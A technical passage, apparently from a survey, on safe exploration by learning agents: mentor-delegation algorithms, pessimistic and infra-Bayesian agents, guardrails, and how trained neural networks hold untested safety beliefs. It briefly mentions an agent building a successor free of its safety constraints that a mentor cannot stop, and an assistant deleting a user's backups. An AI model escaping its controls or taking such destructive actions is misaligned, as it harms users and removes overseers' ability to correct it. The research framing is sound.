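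The mentor has to be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which means it meets two conditions in every state. First, it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so it never enters a trap. Second, its probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run is greater than some ε above 0. With ε = 0.01, the mentor can waste nearly 99 actions out of 100, as long as none of them does permanent damage.

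The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward in each state. It begins with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs an environment with the behaviour of a mentor who is ε-sane in that environment. An environment where B is a trap therefore always comes with a mentor who never uses B.

The algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling:

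1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The agent acts on its own only when the mentor might have taken the same action under every remaining hypothesis. The action is therefore safe unless the agent has dropped the true hypothesis. The agent can infer from its hypotheses what the mentor might do in a state neither of them has visited, so the rule is less strict than Cohen and colleagues' description of it. They describe the agent as taking only actions that it has seen the mentor take in the same state.

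Dropping hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep it asking the mentor for a very long time. The agent may also drop the true hypothesis, but the probability of this is at most η(N − 1).

Delegation becomes rare because the agent learns from it. The agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor helps settle the disagreement. The expected information from each delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent has only ln N to learn in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

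With suitable settings, Kosoy's bound on the share of reward the agent loses is proportional to (1 − γ)^¼, while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−¼). If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound falls to a tenth, and the agent delegates about ten times as many times in total. The loss is relative to the best policy, so the agent becomes nearly optimal even if its mentor is mediocre. Always delegating would not achieve this. On a slot machine without traps, a mentor who pulls arms at random is ε-sane, but an agent that always relied on that mentor would never improve.

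The bound also grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and the designer has to choose the settings for one particular discount factor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called many of the simplifying assumptions unrealistic when it announced the work in *New paper* (2019). In an earlier version of the theory, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy acknowledged that no real human meets the conditions, because a mentor who met them could already avoid any catastrophe.

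In some environments, sanity is also not enough. *Why DRL doesn't work for arbitrary environments* gives a counterexample with an action after which it is too late to correct anything. The difficulty comes from small losses far in the future, which the conditions on the mentor don't rule out. Kosoy explains in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that the plan is to solve a simplified problem that keeps some of the core difficulty, then relax the assumptions one at a time.

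### Asking when there is something to learn

Mentee, the agent that did best in Cohen and colleagues' maze with traps, uses its mentor differently. Most of the time, it maximises expected reward under a universal mixture, but when it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action. It works in any computable environment, and its mentor doesn't have to be near-optimal.

Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might follow. Both have finite entropy and give the truth some weight. For every number of steps m, Mentee calculates V_m, the information it would expect to gain about the environment and the mentor if the mentor took over for m steps. It then defers to the mentor with probability

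β = Σ over m, Σ over k from 0 to m − 1, of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) V_{m,k}}.

Here η is a constant that sets how curious the agent is (not Kosoy's threshold), and V_{m,k} is the value of V_m from k steps earlier.

The formula is very similar to Inq's, and its parts serve the same purposes. But Mentee calculates how much it could learn by following its mentor, whereas Inq considers the most informative behaviour available. If the mentor would never go near the quarry, Mentee has nothing to gain from asking about it.

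Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for agents with a bounded horizon. With probability 1, β goes to zero, so Mentee eventually almost stops asking. Also with probability 1, the value of Mentee's policy is in the long run at least as high as the mentor's:

lim inf of [V_μ(Mentee) − V_μ(mentor)] ≥ 0.

The first result holds because the agent has only a finite amount to learn, which is also why Inq's exploration dies away. Once a lesson would teach Mentee almost nothing, it accurately forecasts what would happen under the mentor's policy. Its forecasts for its own policy are accurate too, so if the mentor's policy were better by a fixed margin, Mentee would notice and switch.

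Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares values from the agent's present position, so it still holds if Mentee walks into a trap while collecting reward. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely, and acknowledge that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction when it is not exploring.

In the maze experiment, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee didn't know the maze or the mentor's habits. For the mentor, it considered every policy that picks at random from some non-empty set of directions in each cell, which makes 15 possibilities per cell and 15¹⁰⁰ policies in total. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (give or take 2.5 points) and earned more than the mentor because it could plan a route to the reward dispensers. It was sometimes slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had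 led it away.

This mentor was perfectly informed about traps, so the experiment shows only how well Mentee uses good advice.

Some researchers have proposed letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead. Cohen and colleagues think a veto is better if the mentor can recognise every danger as it arises. But they expect complex environments to contain dangerous sequences of actions that a mentor would not recognise as dangerous but would never take, because they are so complicated and unfamiliar. Unlike a veto, deferring to the mentor protects the agent from these sequences while it explores.

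### When the total risk has to vanish

Kosoy's agent and Mentee both need a Bayesian posterior, which is usually intractable in complex environments. A second line of work, which began with Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), doesn't need one. The agent only has to judge whether its present situation resembles one the mentor has already handled.

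In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs. If every payoff is 0.999, that probability is 0.37 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after 10,000. Sublinear regret is not enough. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is wrong only 1% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of survival is 0.37. Total regret, not just average regret, has to go to zero as the planned number of steps T grows.

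The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe has happened and not how likely it was. All it can learn from is what the mentor does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that this knowledge transfers between similar situations, which they call local generalisation. Write μ(x, y) for the payoff of action y in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

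|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the mentor's action was safe for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it should be about as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases has to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need that description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure distances between cases.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions is sublinear in T, the worst-case regret goes to 1. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. To prove this, they divide the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one section tells the agent nothing about the others.

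Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions, L = 1 and 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections never get a question. In those sections the agent can only guess between two actions, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but together these mistakes reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, the risk per mistake would be so small that the agent would have about a 0.88 chance of surviving. The proof therefore needs more sections than questions, but fewer sections than steps.

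The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that an ordinary learner could learn if catastrophe were impossible. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the situations can force on the best possible learner. Some simple classes have no such limit, including "brake if the car ahead is closer than some threshold", where the threshold can be any number. An agent can still learn these if the adversary can't choose situations too precisely and the class has a finite VC dimension, a more forgiving measure. In either case, the total regret of Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help.

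### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a single life and no resets could also earn nearly as much as its mentor, with sublinear regret, while asking a sublinear number of questions. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can.

Their environment can have infinitely many states, since an agent in the real world never meets the same state twice. Local generalisation now concerns the effects of actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state differ from those the mentor's action in the current state would give by at most L times the distance between the two states. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state, so it is almost T if the mentor goes to heaven and the agent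 to hell.

The proof is a chain of three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. Suppose a state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, L = 1, T = 10,000, and the mentor's class has Littlestone dimension 2.

The chain starts from a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step and makes at most 2 mistakes. In the first reduction, it sees only a random tenth of these actions, or about 1,000. It then learns from only one mistake in ten, so the bound on its expected number of mistakes rises to 20.

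The second reduction limits the damage per mistake. Before following the learner's suggestion, the agent looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If that state is more than 0.01 away, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. So whenever the agent makes a mistake, it is copying an action the mentor took at most 0.01 away, which adds a risk of at most 0.01, and twenty mistakes add at most 0.2. These checks add only about 200 questions, because about 100 states spaced 0.01 apart cover the whole range for each action.

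The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns reward. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts, one from the agent being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and the other from it taking worse actions in the states it reaches. In the worst case, an agent that departs from the mentor's path loses all later reward. A total risk of 0.2 over 10,000 steps then adds at most 2,000 to the regret, and the 20 mistakes add at most 20.

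| Planned steps T | Share of steps on which the agent asks | Distance that counts as familiar | Expected mistakes, at most | Added risk, at most | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 12% | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10⁸ | 1% | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10¹² | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer life, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls.

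If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This is T^0.75 for n = 1. For n = 10 it is T^0.95, so the agent asks a tenth as often only when T is 10²² times larger. Plaut and colleagues describe such bounds as "only barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists.

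### What the agent needs from its mentor

The three approaches make different demands and offer different guarantees in return.

| | Mentor | Environment | Similarity of states | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | One of N known candidates with finitely many states | No assumption | Close to the best policy |
| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Follows a policy to which the agent's prior gives some weight | Any computable environment | No assumption | At least the mentor's value from the agent's present position |
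| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Fully observed, possibly with infinitely many states | The mentor's actions transfer between nearby states | Close to the mentor's total reward from the start |

Only Kosoy guarantees a result close to the best policy's, and this guarantee requires the mentor to sometimes take the best action. The other two guarantees hold even if the mentor is reckless, but are then of little use. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can find a mentor for it who is almost always safe.

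The first two rows list no similarity assumption because the agent's hypotheses serve the same purpose. A Bayesian agent can apply what it learns in one state to another if its candidate environments connect the two.

### A mentor who uses B

Suppose B is harmless, but Mentee thinks it is a trap with probability 0.95. The mentor knows B is harmless and uses it one time in ten. Mentee knows how often the mentor uses B, and its curiosity constant is 1. Mentee would expect to gain 0.199 units of information from trying B, so a one-step lesson from this mentor is worth a tenth of that, 0.0199. The formula for β gives one-step lessons a weight of 1/2, so Mentee defers with a probability of at least 0.0099 per step. On average, the mentor uses B within about 1,000 steps. The reward of 0.9 shows Mentee that B is not a trap, and Mentee uses B at every step from then on. It earns 0.9 per step, while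 the mentor averages 0.63.

Mentee estimates that a one-step lesson has a 9.5% chance of ending in permanent ruin. It defers anyway because the rule for deferring is based only on information. This is forced exploration with the mentor's judgement in place of random choice, and it is only as safe as that judgement. If the mentor used B just as often without knowing whether it was a trap, Mentee would be no safer than an agent that experimented by itself.

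Kosoy's agent can learn from the mentor's choice even before it sees the result. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, one in which B is a trap that the mentor never uses, and one in which B is harmless and the mentor uses it one time in ten. When the agent draws the "harmless" hypothesis, it would use B itself, but it delegates because the mentor would never use B if it were a trap. If the mentor then uses B, the agent knows immediately that B is harmless.

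If the mentor uses A instead, the odds that B is a trap rise by a factor of 1/0.9. An agent that starts with a 0.95 probability of a trap, and drops hypotheses whose probability falls below η = 0.01, gives up on B after 16 such delegations in a row. Even if B is harmless, this happens with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 0.19. If the agent starts at 0.5, as Kosoy's theorem assumes for two hypotheses, it gives up after 44 delegations, which happens with probability 0.01. A strong false alarm therefore makes lock-in more likely even with a good mentor, though a lower η reduces this risk.

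The same mentor can correct the agent's false belief that an action is safe, without anyone being harmed. Suppose B is a trap and the agent gives this a probability of only 0.05. The agent would use B but has to delegate to the mentor first, and the mentor always uses A. After fifty delegations, the agent's probability of a trap has risen to 0.91. But if it had started at 0.005, it would have dropped the hypothesis of a trap immediately and used B.

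The agent from 2025 has no belief about B that needs correcting. It uses B when its learner suggests B and the mentor has used B in a nearby state, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

### A mentor who shares the fear

Now suppose that B is harmless, but the mentor also believes it is a trap and always uses A. Once Mentee has learned that the mentor always uses A, it expects no information from deferring, so it stops deferring. It still assigns a probability of 0.95 to B being a trap, and it uses A forever. Both guarantees hold, because Mentee no longer defers and it earns exactly as much as its mentor. But it earns 0.3 less per step than it would by using B.

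The agent from 2025 does the same. Whenever its learner suggests B, it finds no state in which the mentor used B, so it asks the mentor, who uses A. Its regret is zero because the mentor also misses the 0.3.

Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this case, since a mentor who never uses B never takes the optimal action and so isn't ε-sane. But all the agent's hypotheses contain sane mentors, so it treats the mentor's avoidance of B as evidence of a trap. After ten delegations, its probability that B is a trap has risen from 0.95 to 0.98, although neither the agent nor the mentor has learned anything about B. Suppose a more sceptical agent also considered that the mentor might be afraid. A frightened mentor uses A whether or not B is a trap, so under that hypothesis the mentor's behaviour is no evidence either way. This scepticism can keep the agent from becoming more convinced that B is a trap, but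 it can't remove the belief the agent already has.

Kosoy considered mentors with imperfect knowledge in an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the mentor has beliefs about the environment but not full knowledge of it, and the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent's policy becomes Bayes-optimal with respect to those beliefs. Kosoy calls this "arguably the best we can expect", because what people know about the world limits what they can guarantee. In this case, though, the mentor's beliefs include the false alarm about B.

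Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring to parenting. Parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. In their comparison, the aim is for the child never to miss a real danger. A child can achieve this and still grow up afraid of many harmless things, including everything the parents wrongly feared.

The mentor's knowledge doesn't always help the agent. A driving instructor may know that a mountain road is safe and still take the motorway every time. In all three designs, the agent learns about danger from what the mentor does and cannot ask what would happen if it used B. So the agent can learn what the mentor knows about B only if the mentor sometimes uses B, or if the designers add another way to pass that knowledge on.

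A mentor who wrongly fears B can correct that fear by using B by accident. If the mentor makes this slip with a fixed probability at each step, deferring stays informative until B has been tried. Since β goes to zero with probability 1, the mentor must eventually slip during a lesson. With a slip rate of 1 in 1,000, this can take about 10 million steps on average. A slip rate ten times lower makes the wait about a hundred times longer, because Mentee asks less often and each lesson is less likely to include a slip. But if the mentor's fear were correct, Mentee would also keep deferring until the mentor slipped, and the slip would put Mentee in the trap.

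## From 2020: agents built to assume the worst

Mentee leaves its experiments to a mentor but otherwise maximises expected reward, so a small enough probability of disaster does not deter it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model of the world predicts for it. Such agents are bound to raise false alarms, which their designers accept in order to avoid disasters that nobody can list in advance.

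### The pessimistic agent

The designers choose a level of pessimism β, such as 0.99. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its candidate environments by posterior probability.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to more than β.
3. It works out the value of each policy in every environment it has kept, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

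In the A/B example, the lowest value of B is 0 if the agent keeps the environment with the trap, and 0.9 if it doesn't. With β = 0.99, the agent leaves that environment out only if the harmless one has a probability above 0.99. The trap's probability p must therefore be below 0.01 for the agent to try B, where previously it had to be below 1/3. For any β of at least one half, this threshold is 1 − β. An agent with p = 0.02 chooses A, worth 0.6, even though B's expected value under its own beliefs is 0.88.

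Such an agent would hardly ever explore, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates what it would earn by following that mentor in that environment. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. Suppose β = 0.99 and p = 0.02, the agent knows that the mentor always uses B, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent draws the harmless environment with probability 0.98, and the margin is below 0.3 with probability 0.15, so it defers on about 15% of steps. If B is harmless, the agent learns this the first time it defers. If the agent instead knows that the mentor always uses A, it expects no gain from deferring and never defers.

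Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They assume that the prior gives some weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. The result holds despite the agent's pessimism because all the environments it keeps eventually match the true environment under the policy it follows. Its worst-case estimate for that policy therefore becomes accurate, though it may still underestimate policies it hasn't tried.

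### Respecting precedent

The agent's other guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event, for example "the agent has opened the main valve". Consider a twin of the true environment μ that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The proof of the 2015 theorem on dogmatic priors used the same kind of threat to keep an agent from leaving a foolish policy, but here the threat protects the agent.

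Until E happens, both environments give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays at its initial value, c. If the twin's weight is greater than 1 − β, the agent is sure to keep it, because the environments it leaves out have less than 1 − β between them. Any plan that would cause E at once then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks something else, or defers to the mentor if every plan is worth 0. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is therefore at least

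1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. The set of environments only has to contain the twin, and it does for every event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either.

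The required β can be very close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β = 0.99 provides no guarantee, and a 99% assurance requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take every action for a long initial period, so that the posterior weight of the true environment is already high when the agent takes over. With a weight close to 1, β = 0.99999 would be enough for the same assurance.

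Every harmless event has a twin too, so the agent is just as reluctant to cause the first cure as the first explosion. It can still outperform its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. They also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these. But they cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

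### Making new events frightening

In a simpler design, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the ordinary Bayes-optimal agent and change only the rewards it considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal mixture includes environments that can pay −L, a large loss. An agent that already earns close to 1 has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most

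1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand brings this down to −1. At that point a mentor takes over.

The first time an easily described event happens, q jumps, because the mixture contains short programs that give a reward of −L from then on. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), for some constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of E therefore doubles the L required.

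The expected number of steps at which low values lead the agent to hand control to a mentor is at most L × ln(1/w(μ)) / (1 − γ), so this limit also doubles when L doubles. It is about 1.4 million for L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.001. The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor at random times, for stretches that become longer but rarer. With the published settings and γ = 0.99, these stretches still take up about 4% of its time at the trillionth step. In return, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), whereas the 2020 agent had no such rate.

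Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It won't achieve any outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

Another option is to leave the agent's goal alone and block individual actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ.

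They tested this on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes and ends the game when a single reward exceeds a certain limit, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each of 10,000 games lasted up to 25 pulls. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and the agent often died. Reward rose with risk up to a point, but when the guardrail allowed a 10% risk per pull, which compounds to a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 pulls, games began to end so early that reward fell.

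Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action, and they have no upper bound on how much the agent loses by avoiding such actions.

### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or there may be too many agents to supervise. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always safely decline to act. At each step it receives an input described by n numbers. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be of any size. The earlier policy works well at one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input, so the possible loss grows with distance.

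Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Suppose committing gives a reward of 1 − L × distance, and the inputs are so widely scattered that their average distance is infinite. An algorithm that always commits at the first step then has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms behave similarly because they start by pulling every arm once.

They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose the agent will live for 1,000 steps, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and L = 1. Committing might yield a reward of either 1 or −999 every time. A single trial could lose 999, while never committing could forgo 1,000. This is the "Heaven or Hell" problem again, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

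Between these extremes, their algorithm experiments only where no single error can be catastrophic. For a life of T steps, it draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show with high confidence that committing there does harm. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a mistake costs at most about 14, which so long a life can absorb. Within the region, the agent is therefore quite bold. Its expected regret is at most of order

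(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first part comes from mistakes inside the region and the second from reward the agent forgoes outside it. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, both grow more slowly than T, but not always by much. Suppose the probability that an input lies beyond distance r is 1/r. The agent then abstains on about 7% of inputs over a million steps and 3.6% over a trillion, including all those where committing would have been harmless. With n = 10, the exponent in the first part is already 0.92.

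The method works because any given loss becomes tolerable if the agent lives long enough. Liaw and Plaut point out that this reasoning doesn't cover traps such as B, which are no safer to test when the agent lives longer.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 2020, Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor proposed a more general theory of worst-case choice in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to some questions but not to others. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent averages over the questions that have probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest. The sequence calls the imaginary opponent that picks the worst environment "Murphy".

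Aryal and colleagues illustrate this with two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out may change at every step, in ways the agent can't predict. The first arm's chance always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm because it guarantees an average win rate of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It doesn't switch even if the first arm has a long winning streak, because past wins are no evidence about the next step.

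In their implementation, each possible account of the world consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. For a total reward f, the agent's worst-case expectation is

minimum over all accounts of (λ × expectation of f under μ + b).

After an observation, the agent multiplies λ by the probability that the account gave the observation. It then adds to b the reward it had expected from the outcomes that didn't occur, and rescales the results. Without this addition, the value of an account that gave the observation a very low probability would shrink towards 0, so the account would look like the worst case. The addition also keeps the agent to the plan it would have chosen before it saw anything. If no question is left open, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

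### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues also ran such an agent in their simulation of safe and risky worlds. The first of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know at first which arm is which. If the world is risky, the first arm sometimes returns −1,000. The published regrets imply a 1% chance of a catastrophe per pull and 100 pulls per run. In a risky world, the first arm therefore returns −9.3 per pull on average and the second returns 0.3, so each pull of the first arm earns 9.6 less than a pull of the second. In a safe world, each pull of the second arm earns 0.4 less than a pull of the first.

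The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. The two Bayesian agents have a prior for both. One is greedy and always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
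|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

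In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian that knew the odds. Neither could avoid every catastrophe, because an agent must learn which arm gives a reward more often before it knows which one to avoid. The median regret of 9.6 is the regret from a single pull of the trapped arm. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled that arm more than 60 times, and Thompson sampling barely helped.

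The 65% is weaker evidence about Bayesian agents in general than it seems, because it depends on the prior. By expected value, the better arm is worth avoiding if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, since 0.04 × 9.6 = 0.96 × 0.4. A greedy Bayesian with a prior of 5% would have been almost as wrong as one with a prior of 1%, but as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The advantage of worst-case choice in this experiment is that the agent's caution doesn't depend on someone setting the prior above 4%.

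In mostly safe worlds, the same caution kept the agent from nearly everything it could have gained. It typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent learns which arm gives rewards more often, but in the worst case it assumes, that arm is also the trapped one, so it treats any sign that an arm is good as a reason to avoid it. The worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so the agent can't learn about the danger by using it, just as an agent can't learn about B by using A.

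Forcing this agent to use the better arm would not necessarily stop it from avoiding that arm later. Over 100 pulls, no plan earns more on average in a risky world than in a safe one. The plan with the best worst case is therefore the best plan for a world that is certain to be risky, and an agent that follows it attributes any number of uneventful pulls to luck. A Bayesian that begins 95% sure of a risky world, by contrast, would start to prefer the better arm after about 600 uneventful pulls. The designers could give the infra-Bayesian agent ordinary probabilities for safe and risky worlds, which the theory allows, but then its choices would again depend on the prior.

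A worst-case agent may also turn down information that is safe to gather. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) models someone who can pay for samples before betting on one of two urns, only one of which has known odds. The more uncertain this person is about the other urn, the more samples they buy, up to a point. Beyond that point, they buy none and immediately bet on the urn with known odds.

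### When caution is worth its price

The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be for the infra-Bayesian agent's caution to be worthwhile, with the rest of the experiment unchanged. It compares always pulling the better arm with always avoiding it, and leaves out anything the agent might learn along the way.

| Cost of one catastrophe | Avoiding the better arm pays if the probability of a risky world is above | Average gain from 100 pulls of the better arm if 1% of worlds are risky |
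|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | −60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | −9,960 |

When a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the agent in mostly safe worlds gives up an average of 30 per run for protection it doesn't need. If the loss is 10,000, the same behaviour in those worlds saves an average of 60 per run.

The case for assuming the worst is strongest when designers trust neither their probabilities nor their list of dangers. In the trap bandit, an agent that always avoids the better arm has a regret of at most 40 per run, while one that always uses it can expect to lose 960 in a risky world. A designer with no idea how common risky worlds are might want to keep the larger of these regrets as small as possible. The best way to do that is to use the better arm with a probability of only 4%, which is close to what the infra-Bayesian agent does.

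A fixed level of pessimism is cruder because it ignores the stakes. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent refuses B whenever p is at least 0.01. Maximising expected value gives the same threshold only if the loss from a trap is 99 times the possible gain from B. In the original A/B example, the loss is only twice the gain, so at p = 0.02 the agent is too cautious and forgoes an average of 0.28 per step. If the loss were 1,000 times the gain, the agent would be too bold, because it would still use B at p = 0.005, when it should refuse.

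An agent also gives up less by being cautious if someone else may settle the question. Suppose the agent knows that a reliable report on B will arrive in ten steps, and γ = 0.99. By waiting, it gives up 0.029 if B is harmless and avoids a loss of 0.6 if B is a trap, so it should wait if p is above about 0.05. That threshold rises to 0.24 if the report is a hundred steps away, and to 1/3 if no report is coming. Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, finds a similar effect for an agent that is averse to ambiguity, which becomes more reluctant to try an uncertain arm itself if it gains access to a reliable source of information about that arm.

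## Safety beliefs that neither training nor deployment tests

The ideal agents studied so far keep explicit probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's AI assistants, do neither. They compute their outputs from billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs score well. Most theorems about ideal agents therefore don't apply to them. But a lack of evidence about untried actions is a problem for any learner, and for the people who must decide whether a trained model is safe.

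Philosophers dispute whether neural networks have beliefs. Researchers usually say a model has a belief if it answers and acts as though the belief were true.

### Two models with the same training record

Training scores a model only in the situations it meets:

training loss = average, over all visited situations, of the penalty for the model's output.

If two models give the same output in every visited situation, every term in this average is the same for both, so they have exactly the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. This holds for any kind of model.

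Suppose an office assistant practises on a million tasks, none of which allow it to delete a backup. A version that would delete backups if a user asked it to free some space gets the same score as a version that would ask before deleting them.

Which version emerges then depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. These make some solutions easier to reach than others, much as a prior makes some environments more probable. The analogy is limited, because a Bayesian agent that uses only A keeps its probability of a trap at exactly 0.95, while a network uses many of the same weights for A and B. Training on A can therefore change how the network would treat B, in either direction, without any evidence about B. No theorem guarantees that a network's untested belief will stay the same or improve during training.

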